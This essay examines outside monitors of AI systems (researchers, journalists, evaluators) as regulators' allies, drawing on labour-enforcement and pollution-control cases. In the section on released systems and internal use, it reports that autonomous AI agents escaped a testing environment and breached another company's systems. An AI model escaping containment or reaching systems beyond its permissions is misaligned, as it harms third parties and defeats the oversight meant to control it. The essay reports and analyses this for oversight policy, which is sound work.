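# Independent outside monitors in the oversight of AI systems

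## Who monitors AI from outside, and what the claim about allies says

An outside monitor is a person or organisation, other than the developer or the state, that examines an AI system and can report what it finds. University researchers, testing organisations, journalists, watchdog groups and ordinary users all do this work. It matters for public policy because governments have begun to regulate AI developers but know far less about AI systems than the developers do. California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December) and the European Union's AI Act all place duties on companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. All three laws depend heavily on information that the companies supply about themselves.

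*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concludes that frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what risks they carry. It cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on public transparency. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of the models once in use.

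Regulators cannot fine a company for a fault they don't know about, and they may not know enough to ask the right questions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this problem as circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. Other industries have addressed this by law. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. AI rules mostly take effect when a system is released and require little disclosure before then. Outside monitors are another way to get the missing information, which is the starting point for the claim that regulators need them as allies.

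### The kinds of outside monitor

Academic researchers are the best documented group. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, mostly at computing conferences. These researchers typically query a deployed product many times and measure its errors, or they inspect a public dataset. They can establish a statistical pattern with some rigour, but they seldom see a commercial product's training data or the company's own test results.

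Journalists use a wider mix of material. The newsrooms that Birhane and colleagues studied receive tips from the public, collect data automatically from websites, ask readers to donate records of what a platform showed them, and interview people. Watchdog groups and public-interest law firms also use public-records requests, forensic analysis of devices, and lawsuits, which can force the release of documents that testing would never reveal. Affected users see more of the harm than any of these groups but less of the system. A user knows what a chatbot told her but usually cannot tell whether thousands of others received the same answer. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology.

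Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models or safety practices with some cooperation from the developer. They may examine a model before its public release, and an embedded evaluator, who works for a period inside the developer's offices or systems, may see more. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

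Some lists are broader. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit law, counts regulators as independent auditors, alongside journalists, law firms and affected communities. That grouping suits a study of everyone who checks a company, but it would make it harder to ask whether regulators need help from people outside government.

### First-, second- and third-party assessment

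Bommasani and colleagues classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the developer. In first-party assessment, the developer tests its own model. In second-party assessment, it hires a contractor to do so. In third-party assessment, the testers have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The report gives three reasons for wanting third-party assessment. The first is scale, because thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any internal team has. The second is diversity, because developers' staff tend to differ in background and location from the people whom AI systems harm most, and a wider pool of testers notices different things. The third is independence from the company's commercial interest.

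These reasons do not apply equally to every outsider. Scale and diversity depend on thousands of people having access to the system, as they do with a public chatbot but not with an unreleased model. When the developer chooses who may test, only a handful of specialist organisations take part, and their independence becomes the main reason for using them.

Sources also differ on how independent a third-party auditor must be. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, report an older convention in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to carry out the audit. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Under the California report's division, the same nonprofit looks like a second-party contractor. The older convention also does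 not count a newspaper investigation as an audit. Birhane and colleagues avoid the difficulty by calling auditors internal if they have a contract and external if they do not.

The contract test is useful because an evaluator may take no fee and still depend on the developer for what it can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) describes an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material and lets evaluators disclose that it has made major redactions. The label "third party" on a report is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was independent.

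### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Anyone who types questions into a public chatbot has it, and so does a researcher who sends ten thousand automated queries.

White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal computations. The tester can then look for signs of deception inside the model even when its written answer shows none.

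Whether an outside monitor needs deeper access depends on the problem. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and their access to the target model. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. When the task was to spot lies by four large language models, the first internal layer that the researchers opened to the auditor made the crucial difference.

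The researchers built small classifiers on synthetic data for the first two tasks, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that an outsider with only black-box access can do useful work on discrimination but would struggle against a company that tampers with the evidence.

### Released systems and internal use

All of this assumes that the outsider can reach the system. Once a system is released, outsiders can learn about it whether or not its developer wants them to. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny as sources. In their account, internal use (a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any public release) produces none of these. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose, and regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist.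 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise ranks internal systems as the least transparent to AI researchers and the least understood by them.

The hidden systems may also be riskier. Kwon and Casper note that inside companies, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and companies may let a model read proprietary code or launch training runs. SB 53 covers internal use and requires quarterly summaries of its risks, but it provides no way for anyone independent to verify them.

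"None" is slightly too strong, because an internal system can do damage that outsiders notice. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The breach triggered no mandatory report under SB 53, whose definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

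### The claim and its premises

The claim about allies says that effective oversight of AI depends on regulators having outside monitors to work with. It rests on four premises:

1. Regulators working alone miss important problems.
2. Outside monitors can detect some of those problems.
3. The findings reach an authority in a form it can use.
4. The authority can act on them, and will.

Facial recognition provides a well-known case for the first premise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial systems for years, but Raji and colleagues report that it overlooked differences in accuracy between demographic groups until an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to them. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The institute sets standards and has no power to punish, so the case shows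 a gap in government testing rather than a failure of enforcement. A more general reason for the premise, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to match the pace of the industry. Yet public bodies with staff and access can detect problems themselves. Brundage and colleagues also record that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

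*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bears on the second premise. It examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously than developers did. Only developers could report with authority on where training data came from, what a model cost, or content moderators' working conditions. The study measured who reports on what and left out cooperative evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so it provides little evidence of how well outsiders do on the gravest risks.

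Evidence on the third premise is more mixed. Birhane and colleagues judged that the effects of academic audits were often unclear, and only 14% of the abstracts of product audits mentioned accountability. They rated journalistic audits the most consequential, but they based this on ProPublica and The Markup, which are two of the most prominent outlets in the field and not a random sample. Audits that named a specific product and made a specific demand fared better than more general ones. Even a sound finding may be useless to an official if it does not identify a company, a product and a rule the company may have broken.

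The fourth premise concerns the authority, and better monitoring cannot make it true. Journalists' work on Facebook's advertising tools helped lead to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required the company to stop using one of them for housing advertisements. That outcome depended on an existing law against housing discrimination and a department willing to enforce it. Many of the harms that people fear from frontier systems are not covered by such settled law.

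Outside monitors can also change a company's conduct without a regulator. Gender Shades led to improvements in products already on the market, and campaigners have won cases directly in court. These successes show that outside monitoring works, but they don't show whether regulators need it.

### The strong and the weak reading

On the weak reading, a regulator with outside monitors as allies finds and corrects more problems than it would without them. This reading is true if all four premises hold even some of the time, and the remaining dispute is over how large the benefit is and what it costs.

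On the strong reading, no regulator could oversee AI effectively without allies. The four premises do not establish this, because they describe only the staff and powers regulators have now. The strong reading also requires that a government could not fill the gap by hiring specialists and giving them rights of inspection. Nuclear regulation is a precedent that counts against this assumption, since there the state secured its own access.

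Writers who come close to the strong reading usually give reasons besides detection. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision, partly to keep power over AI from gathering in one institution. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), points to governments that have banned platforms or punished companies for political ends, and calls for watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils to check both governments and companies. Distrust of the state is a reason to have independent monitors, but a weaker reason to make them the state's allies, and a monitor who works closely with a regulator may lose some of the independence that made it valuable. How closely they should work together is a question for theories of enforcement such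 as that of Matthew Amengual, who studies routine working ties between officials and groups that want the rules enforced.

### The stages of a finding

One way to test the premises is to follow a finding from the AI system to the sanction. A monitor gets access to the system, detects a problem, makes it public, and brings it to an authority, which may then enforce a rule. The order varies. A journalist often publishes before any official knows about the problem, an evaluator under contract may need the developer's consent to publish, and some complaints go to an authority in private.

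A problem must pass all five stages to end in enforcement, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem that reaches a stage has an even chance of passing it. About three problems in a hundred would then end in enforcement. Doubling the chance at any single stage, for example by opening every model to inspection, would raise that figure only to about six.

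## Why a regulator with outside allies may enforce better

In the 2000s, some labour inspectors in Argentina closed hundreds of illegal workshops, even though their agencies were short of money and open to pressure from politicians and interest groups. Standard theories of government predict that such agencies will fail. In *Pathways to Enforcement*, Amengual (2014) attributes the inspectors' success to help from outside the state, and he states the claim about allies precisely enough to test.

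Earlier research offered two main explanations of why some agencies enforce the law and others don't. The first was that an agency acts when its political masters, or organised groups such as unions, press it to. The second, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, was that officials enforce the law when the state recruits them on merit and protects their careers, because they can then resist outside pressure.

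Amengual found both the political and the Weberian explanations of enforcement incomplete. Even when a minister demands enforcement, an inspector may have no car to reach the factory. The Weberian view treats an agency's independence and its practical means as inseparable, but an agency can have one without the other. For example, two agencies may be equally open to political influence even though only one has a database of past inspections.

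### Three tasks and two variables

Amengual divides enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must get information about violations, by going out to look or waiting for reports. They must choose a response, such as a fine, a negotiated timetable or advice, that gives the firm a reason to comply and makes compliance possible. And they must resist obstruction, which is hard because employers can nearly always get officials to listen, while the workers whom a rule protects may be scattered or afraid of dismissal.

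How well inspectors manage these tasks depends on two variables. The first is linkages, meaning routine working ties between enforcement officials and groups in society that want the rules enforced. A union whose officers meet inspectors every morning has a linkage with the agency, while a crowd protesting outside the ministry only puts pressure on it. The union can help with all three tasks: it can tell inspectors which firms cheat, lend them a car, and support them when a powerful firm tries to stop them. Such ties help little if the group has nothing to offer.

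The second variable is administrative resources, meaning an agency's own staff, equipment, information systems and planning ability. An agency with neither linkages nor resources can do very little. When resources are low but linkages are strong, Amengual expects "society-dependent" enforcement, in which inspectors go where the linked group sends them and stop when the link breaks. When an agency has both linkages and substantial resources, he expects co-produced enforcement, in which the agency and the group each supply part of the work. Enforcement is then more intense, and officials can direct some of it according to their own priorities.

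### Four industries in Argentina

Argentina suited the research because its provinces run most labour inspections under the same national law. Amengual spent 16 months there in 2008 and 2009, conducted more than 190 interviews and surveyed 169 inspectors in six provinces. He compared Córdoba with the city of Buenos Aires, the Federal Capital, which functions as a province for this purpose. The two had similar rates of union membership and governments that broadly favoured enforcing labour law. Neither had an independent inspectorate. In Córdoba most inspectors owed their jobs to political connections, and in the capital 99% had contracts that the government could end at any time.

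Córdoba's inspectors made 8.6 visits per thousand residents of the provincial capital, compared with 3.8 in France, and they did so with much help from unions. Unions requested 73% of the visits in 2007 and 2008. About 50 inspectors shared two cars and had no system for recording which firms they had visited. Of the inspectors who answered a survey, 71% said a union representative almost always came along, and 62% said the union almost always provided a car.

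The effect on where inspectors went was large. In Córdoba's brick kilns, at least 96% of workers were unregistered, so they lacked benefits such as social security, and several children had died at the worksites. Newspapers covered the deaths, and the province's labour secretary made child labour a priority. Inspectors still visited the kilns only 1.8 times a month, on average, in the second half of 2008. The metal industry, where about 30% of workers were unregistered, received 28 visits a month. It employed under 2% of the province's workers but accounted for over 7% of inspections.

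Political demand explains this poorly. The kiln owners were mostly unorganised and put up no real resistance, whereas the metal employers had enough influence to secure cabinet posts. However, the metalworkers' union had nine leaders who regularly checked workshops and a network of about 200 delegates, while the brickworkers' union had some 200 members and few resources. An association of Bolivian residents took up the kiln workers' cause, but inspectors worked only with unions and never formed a working relationship with it.

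In Buenos Aires the pattern was nearly the reverse. The same metalworkers' union was active there, and the metal industry broke the law about as often, yet the industry received only 2% of inspections in 2005. One union leader complained that five requests had gone unanswered for almost a year. Unions had to apply to a central office instead of approaching inspectors directly, partly because they had no party alliance with the governing coalition.

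The city's garment workshops got far more attention. After a fire in 2006 killed a family living in one of them, inspectors began working with La Alameda, an organisation with wide contacts among Bolivian migrants. La Alameda sent workers to take jobs in suspect workshops and report what they saw. Inspectors found violations in 97% of the workshops it identified. American inspectors found them in 49% of their garment investigations between 1996 and 2000. The agency closed about 500 workshops within a few months of the fire and another 713 in the first eight months of 2007, and it pursued the clothing brands that bought from them.

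La Alameda could not have done this alone. The capital had one inspector for every 15,000 workers, compared with one for every 35,000 in Córdoba. It also had a database that let officials plan campaigns and track the results.

| Industry | Tie with a capable outside group | Agency's own resources | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick kilns, Córdoba | None | Low | Almost none |
| Metal, Córdoba | Strong (union) | Low | High, where the union asked for it |
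| Metal, Buenos Aires | Weak | Higher | Low |
| Garments, Buenos Aires | Strong (La Alameda) | Higher | High, and planned by the agency |

Four industries are a small sample, and they differ in more than these two variables. Similarities between the kilns and the garment workshops strengthen the comparison. Both had migrant workers, weak unions, extreme violations and deaths that made the newspapers, so scandal alone cannot explain why only one of them saw a crackdown. However, Amengual mainly measured the activity of inspectors. He acknowledges that he lacked the data to measure the garment campaign's effect on working conditions, and the campaign slowed when a new government took office at the end of 2007.

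Amengual found that political influence sometimes made enforcement possible. Political scientists normally use "capture" for a regulated industry's control over its regulator. In Córdoba a union had captured the inspectors, and where its interests matched the law, Amengual writes, "capture leads to enforcement". His doctoral thesis, *Enforcement without autonomy* (2011), applies the same framework to environmental rules. *Reality check in the factory*, from MIT News, describes a case from his later book in which the province of Tucumán hired regulators straight from industry on short contracts, and they pushed polluting sugar mills towards compliance. Amengual attributes this partly to environmental campaigners, whose pressure made the mills want a regulator between them and the protesters.

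### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature overseeing an agency, much like an agency overseeing a firm, cannot watch everything. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two ways of coping with this. In police-patrol oversight, officials search for problems themselves, while in fire-alarm oversight they wait for affected or interested parties to report them.

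Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarises McCubbins and Schwartz's argument that the US Congress may control federal agencies even when it appears to make little effort to monitor them. Interest groups complain about agency misconduct, and the prospect of complaints deters some of it. Congress can also choose which groups' complaints it hears by making it easier for some groups than for others to gain access to an agency.

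The distinction, applied to regulators and firms, helps to describe Amengual's cases. Córdoba's inspectorate responded mostly to fire alarms. The inspectorate in Buenos Aires answered some alarms and also patrolled. In 2005 the commercial workers' union made only 0.1% of requests, but shops and other commercial firms received 7% of inspections. However, the alarm model covers only the supply of information, and a linkage provides much more. La Alameda, for example, helped inspectors before, during and after their visits.

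Alarms also raise a problem of trust, because the people who sound them have a stake in the outcome. Bawn discusses a formal model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins that gives three reasons why an official might believe such a report:

- The informant went to some expense to make it.
- The informant would pay a penalty for lying, for instance through a damaged reputation.
- The informant is known to want the same thing as the official.

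Bawn adds that the groups on either side of a regulatory issue usually hold more extreme views than the officials between them, and that the officials know this. In her example, legislators are more certain of what the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wants from air-quality rules than of what the existing rules achieve. A regulator with similar knowledge of an informant's views can at least allow for the direction of its bias.

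The model also implies that the most credible informants are often the best organised. In Bawn's reading, an organised group already has the expertise to understand a policy and expects to deal with officials again, so it has a reputation to protect. An unorganised group must spend effort just to find out what is happening. In AI oversight, this would favour an established testing organisation over a chatbot user with a single bad experience, even when the user is right.

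### Tripartism as a guard against capture

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, considered how outside groups could reduce the risk of industry capturing its regulators. A regulator who deals with the same firm for years can learn to trust it, go easy on honest mistakes and save both sides the cost of a legal fight. The same long relationship makes it easier for the firm to corrupt the regulator. Governments can rotate staff, limit officials' discretion or give each agency several industries to oversee, but these measures also prevent useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the close relationship and adding a third party. A public-interest group would receive the information that the regulator has, join the negotiations and be able to prosecute the firm if the regulator would not.

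Their argument uses game theory. The firm can comply or evade, and the agency can be flexible or harsh. Both do fairly well if the firm complies and the agency is flexible, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Label the payoffs in the usual way for a prisoner's dilemma: *T* (temptation) for exploiting a cooperative partner, *R* (reward) for mutual cooperation, *P* (punishment) for mutual hostility and *S* (sucker's payoff) for being exploited, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Now suppose that a captured agency gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. If both sides face the same payoffs, then

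- the agency's gain from being harsh to a firm that complies is α(*S* − *R*) + (1 − α)(*T* − *R*);
- its gain from punishing a firm that evades is α(*P* − *T*) + (1 − α)(*P* − *S*).

Both gains shrink as α rises, which oddly implies that some capture is desirable. Take illustrative payoffs of *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0. The gain from harassing honest firms is 1 − 4α, which reaches zero at α = 0.25. The gain from punishing cheats is 2 − 4α, which reaches zero at α = 0.5. Between those values, the agency leaves honest firms alone but still punishes cheats. Above 0.5, it stops punishing cheats too. In the theory, the public-interest group's job is to tolerate capture that only ends the harassment and to expose capture that also protects cheats.

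A firm could try to capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answer with "contestability", the idea that a credible threat to take part can achieve much of what taking part would. They cite an Australian consumer federation that could sit on only about 50 product-standards committees. The standards body still alerted it to other relevant committees, because the federation would probably have found out later and caused political trouble.

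Someone must still decide which group gets the seat. Their notes discuss letting political parties put the choice to voters in their platforms, or giving every citizen a voucher to direct public money to a group. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, goes further and proposes that the people affected by AI hold part of the decision-making authority themselves.

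Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so giving such groups regulatory powers may not serve the general welfare. Nothing in the game ensures that a public-interest group wants what the public wants. For example, a group that raises money by winning prosecutions might prefer the harshness that counts as waste in the first formula.

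### Synergy, and the dispute over insulation

Evans (1996), in *Government Action, Social Capital and Development*, reviewed cases of what he calls state-society synergy, in which officials and citizens in poorer countries achieved more together than either could alone. He distinguishes complementarity, a division of labour in which, for example, the state builds a dam and farmers share out the water, from embeddedness, which means personal and working ties between officials and citizens. In Taiwan's irrigation associations, most staff were local and many farmed in the area, so they could not easily ignore a neighbour's complaint. Evans concludes that most successful cases combined complementarity and embeddedness.

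Evans also asks whether this approach works only in societies that already have strong traditions of trust. The Taiwanese farmers were not unusually trusting of one another, and north-eastern Brazil, where similar schemes delivered sewers and health care, had no special history of civic cooperation. A competent government seemed to be the scarcer requirement. *Social Capital*, a later review by Woolcock and Narayan, found that the synergy view had the most empirical support of four approaches to how social networks affect development. Evans called his generalisations exploratory because they came from a small number of cases.

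All these writers want regulators or other officials to work with outsiders, but they disagree about how much an agency should be insulated from interest groups while it does so.

Evans argues that close ties are safe when the bureaucracy is coherent and professional, because merit recruitment, good salaries and long careers stop officials' contacts from turning into favours and bribes. The inspectors Amengual studied had almost none of these protections, yet some enforced the law well because a group with an interest in enforcement had gained access to the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite see drawbacks in insulating an agency from outside influence, even when that is possible, and rely on rival interests to check each other. McCubbins and Schwartz were concerned with how elected politicians control agencies, and an agency that nobody outside could influence would itself be a problem for that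 control.

A government that follows Evans would build a professional agency before opening it to outsiders, but Amengual's evidence suggests that a weak agency can open to outsiders without becoming professional first.

Dewey and Ronconi (2023), in *Weberian Civil Service and Labor Enforcement*, tested the case for insulation across more than a hundred countries. They ranked countries on an index that combines the number of labour inspectors, relative to the workforce, with the penalties for breaking minimum-wage law. Countries whose administrations scored one point higher on a survey scale of professionalism and independence ranked about 14 places higher. When they controlled for national income, population, land area and urbanisation, the difference fell to about 4 places and was no longer statistically significant. With a second measure of bureaucratic quality, the difference was 20 places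 before these controls and 6 after, and the latter was only weakly significant.

To separate cause from correlation, Dewey and Ronconi then used differences in bureaucratic quality that they could link to past wars and to English common law. The estimates rose to about 21 places on both measures. These historical factors predicted bureaucratic quality only weakly, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a zero effect. The method also assumes that a country's legal tradition affects labour enforcement only through its civil service. That is doubtful, because it could also shape penalties directly.

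The study therefore gives moderate support to professional independence, but it tests joint enforcement only indirectly. Its index covers the number of inspectors and the penalties set by law, so it cannot show whether inspectors visit the right firms. It also does not measure linkages, so it cannot show whether an independent agency does better with allies than without them. Amengual compared only agencies that lacked independence, so the two findings could both be true.

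Dewey and Ronconi's fieldwork is more troubling for him. They studied La Salada, a market of 8,000 stalls selling sweatshop-made clothes about a kilometre outside the Federal Capital, in an area that a different government inspects. About 200,000 people worked in the economy around it, none of them properly registered, yet inspectors left the market alone. Interviewees described money from the market going to political campaigns, and officials valued the cheap clothing and the jobs. An agency open to political influence can be influenced by anyone with something to offer, including, at La Salada, the market's managers.

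### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much an ally might add. The figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a regulator working alone catches a given violation with probability 0.10. Outside monitors detect it with probability 0.40, pass it on in usable form half the time, and see the regulator act on half of those tips. The chance that the outside route succeeds is 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The violation escapes only if both routes fail, so the joint probability of catching it is

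1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19.

If the regulator acted on every usable tip, the outside route would succeed with probability 0.20 and the joint probability would rise to 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.28. If it acted on none, the joint probability would fall to 0.10, however well the outsiders investigated.

If every violation caught carries a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $1.0 million with the regulator alone, $1.9 million with allies and $2.8 million when the regulator follows up every tip. A firm that cares only about money and would save $1.5 million by breaking the rule would break it in the first case and comply in the other two. In Amengual's terms, linkages raise the share of findings that arrive in usable form, while administrative resources and political backing raise the share the agency acts on.

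The calculation assumes that the two routes are independent, so whether the regulator catches a violation does not change the odds that the outside route will. The joint figure would be 0.10 if outsiders led the agency only to violations it would have caught anyway, and 0.20 if the two routes never caught the same violation. An ally is therefore most useful where the agency does not look, as La Alameda was in the hidden workshops.

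### Favouritism, silent victims and small budgets

Enforcement that follows tips may favour whoever can supply them. Officials in Córdoba told Amengual that union requests had caused a "deformation" that kept them from targeting informal work, fraudulent firms and child labour. Dewey and Ronconi similarly argue that union lobbying in Argentina generally draws inspectors to registered firms, where union members work, and away from unregistered ones, where violations are more likely.

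An overall average can hide this. In the worked example, suppose half of all violations affect people with an organised group behind them and half affect people without one. If outsiders detect 80% of the first kind and none of the second, their average detection rate is still 40%. The chance of catching a violation is then 0.28 for people with a group and 0.10 for the rest. The average is still 0.19, but all the benefit goes to the people with a group. An AI regulator could face the same imbalance if its allies mostly tested public chatbots, since it would hear a lot about those and little about models used internally.

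The agency can correct some of this if it has the means to set its own priorities. In Buenos Aires the construction union made 66% of requests in 2005, but construction received 36% of inspections. This filtering also left requests from the metalworkers unanswered. The choice of ally matters as well. In MIT News' *Bringing the law to the factory*, Amengual says La Alameda's contacts let inspectors find "highly vulnerable workers" they could never have located otherwise. The objection therefore applies most to an agency that depends on one kind of group, and less to one that looks for partners among people who do not normally complain.

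Amengual accepts that governments could use his findings as an excuse for small agency budgets, but he told MIT News that alliances "shouldn't be a replacement for strengthening bureaucracies". He adds in his paper that inspectors who depend completely on outsiders make existing inequalities between groups worse, and that an agency that has come to rely on its allies is crippled if the relationship ends. He recommends that agencies use alliances while they build up their own resources, with the goal of being strong in both.

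The worked example supports his point. Suppose a government cuts the agency because outsiders are helping for free, until the agency catches only 5% of violations on its own and can act on only a quarter of the usable tips. The outside route now succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the probability that at least one route catches a violation is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or just under 0.10. The regulator with allies now catches slightly fewer violations than it did alone before the cuts.

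## What outside monitors achieved in pollution control

Amengual could count inspections in Argentina, but he lacked the data to show that working conditions improved as a result. Pollution is easier to study because instruments can measure what leaves an exhaust pipe or a chimney. Researchers have used such readings to study cars and factories in the United States, China and India. The main Chinese and Indian studies are randomised experiments, so they give stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of four industries.

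### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators approved new car models mainly on the basis of laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to know how much European diesel cars emitted on American roads, so it commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure this. The engineers report that they proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

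The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over set routes in California. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. They tested two of the cars on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator.

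Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results that May in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of common air pollutants, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory.

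The road tests did not reveal the cause of the difference. For about a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to fix the problem. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015, the Air Resources Board then tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, found that the recall had helped only a little, and widened its testing to look for the cause. The two agencies made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the readings. Volkswagen then admitted that its software detected official tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. The notice covered roughly 482,000 cars.

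The university (WVU) could test a car without asking its manufacturer, but it could not make Volkswagen explain the result or stop selling cars. The board (CARB) had those powers and could in principle have run the same road tests, but it relied on laboratory tests, which the cars passed, so it had little reason to suspect them. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, summed up the division of labour as "ICCT initiated, WVU investigated, CARB 'carried the torch'", and wrote that serendipity "played a major role".

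Three cars were too few to show how common high emissions were. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) reported road data for 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. The European data came from other organisations, nearly all of them involved in a European Commission group working to add road tests to the approval rules. Even with this wider sample, the Volkswagen case cannot show how often outsiders succeed, since nobody knows how many cars with similar cheats were never tested.

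### Public and private complaints in China

Chinese regulators already have continuous measurements from the country's largest polluters, so researchers there could study the effect of outside pressure separately from the effect of new information. Under rules issued in 2013, local authorities must publish hourly readings from these plants alongside the limit for each one. By January 2020 the monitoring system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of China's industrial air and water pollution. Even so, more than a third of them broke a limit in 2019.

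Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints would change this. They randomly assigned about one plant in seven to a control group, about one in seven to a public group, and the rest to a private group, then checked the readings every day for eight months in 2020. When a plant in the control group broke a limit, they did nothing. When a plant in the private group broke one, a volunteer complained to the local environmental bureau by direct message, website or hotline, or telephoned the plant itself. When a plant in the public group broke one, a volunteer posted nearly the same words on Weibo, a social media platform, and tagged the bureau.

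On an average day, 0.94% of control plants were in violation. Private complaints reduced this rate by about 24% and public complaints by about 62%. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Private complaints had smaller effects on both, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

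Plants could respond quickly because most didn't need to build anything. When the researchers accompanied inspectors, they saw that almost all large plants already had the equipment to meet the limits, but managers sometimes switched it off to save energy. When plants responded to public complaints, their pollution usually fell far below the limit, as would be expected if they had turned the equipment back on. Complaints might achieve less where compliance takes years of construction.

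Publicity seems to have mattered because officials feared unrest. Staff at two local bureaus told the researchers that preventing unrest was a key aim, and that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of unrest over pollution. To test this explanation, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Bureaus replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts and about 21% of the promoted ones, and documented an on-site inspection or audit over 60% more often after a promoted post. Threats to take a complaint to a higher level of government made no measurable difference. In the published version of the paper, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) conclude that public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

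This kind of pressure can also be faked. Officials responded to purchased likes as a sign of public concern, but anyone with a small budget could buy them, and a company could do so to direct inspectors towards a competitor. Chinese law limits the damage because an inspector must confirm a violation on site before the bureau can punish it.

Inspectors might also have neglected other plants while they dealt with the complaints. To check, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to receive complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Control plants in the 95% cities were no dirtier than those in the 70% cities. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, but this estimate was only weakly significant. Every city received some complaints, so the experiment had no complaint-free city for comparison.

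The data were public, but the outsiders had to do a lot of work to check them. The raw readings showed 12,596 violations. Twelve graduate students spent four to five hours a day checking these, and the team counted only 5,366 as real. One common error came from instruments that kept running after production had stopped. A group that complained about every high reading would have sent the bureaus many false alarms.

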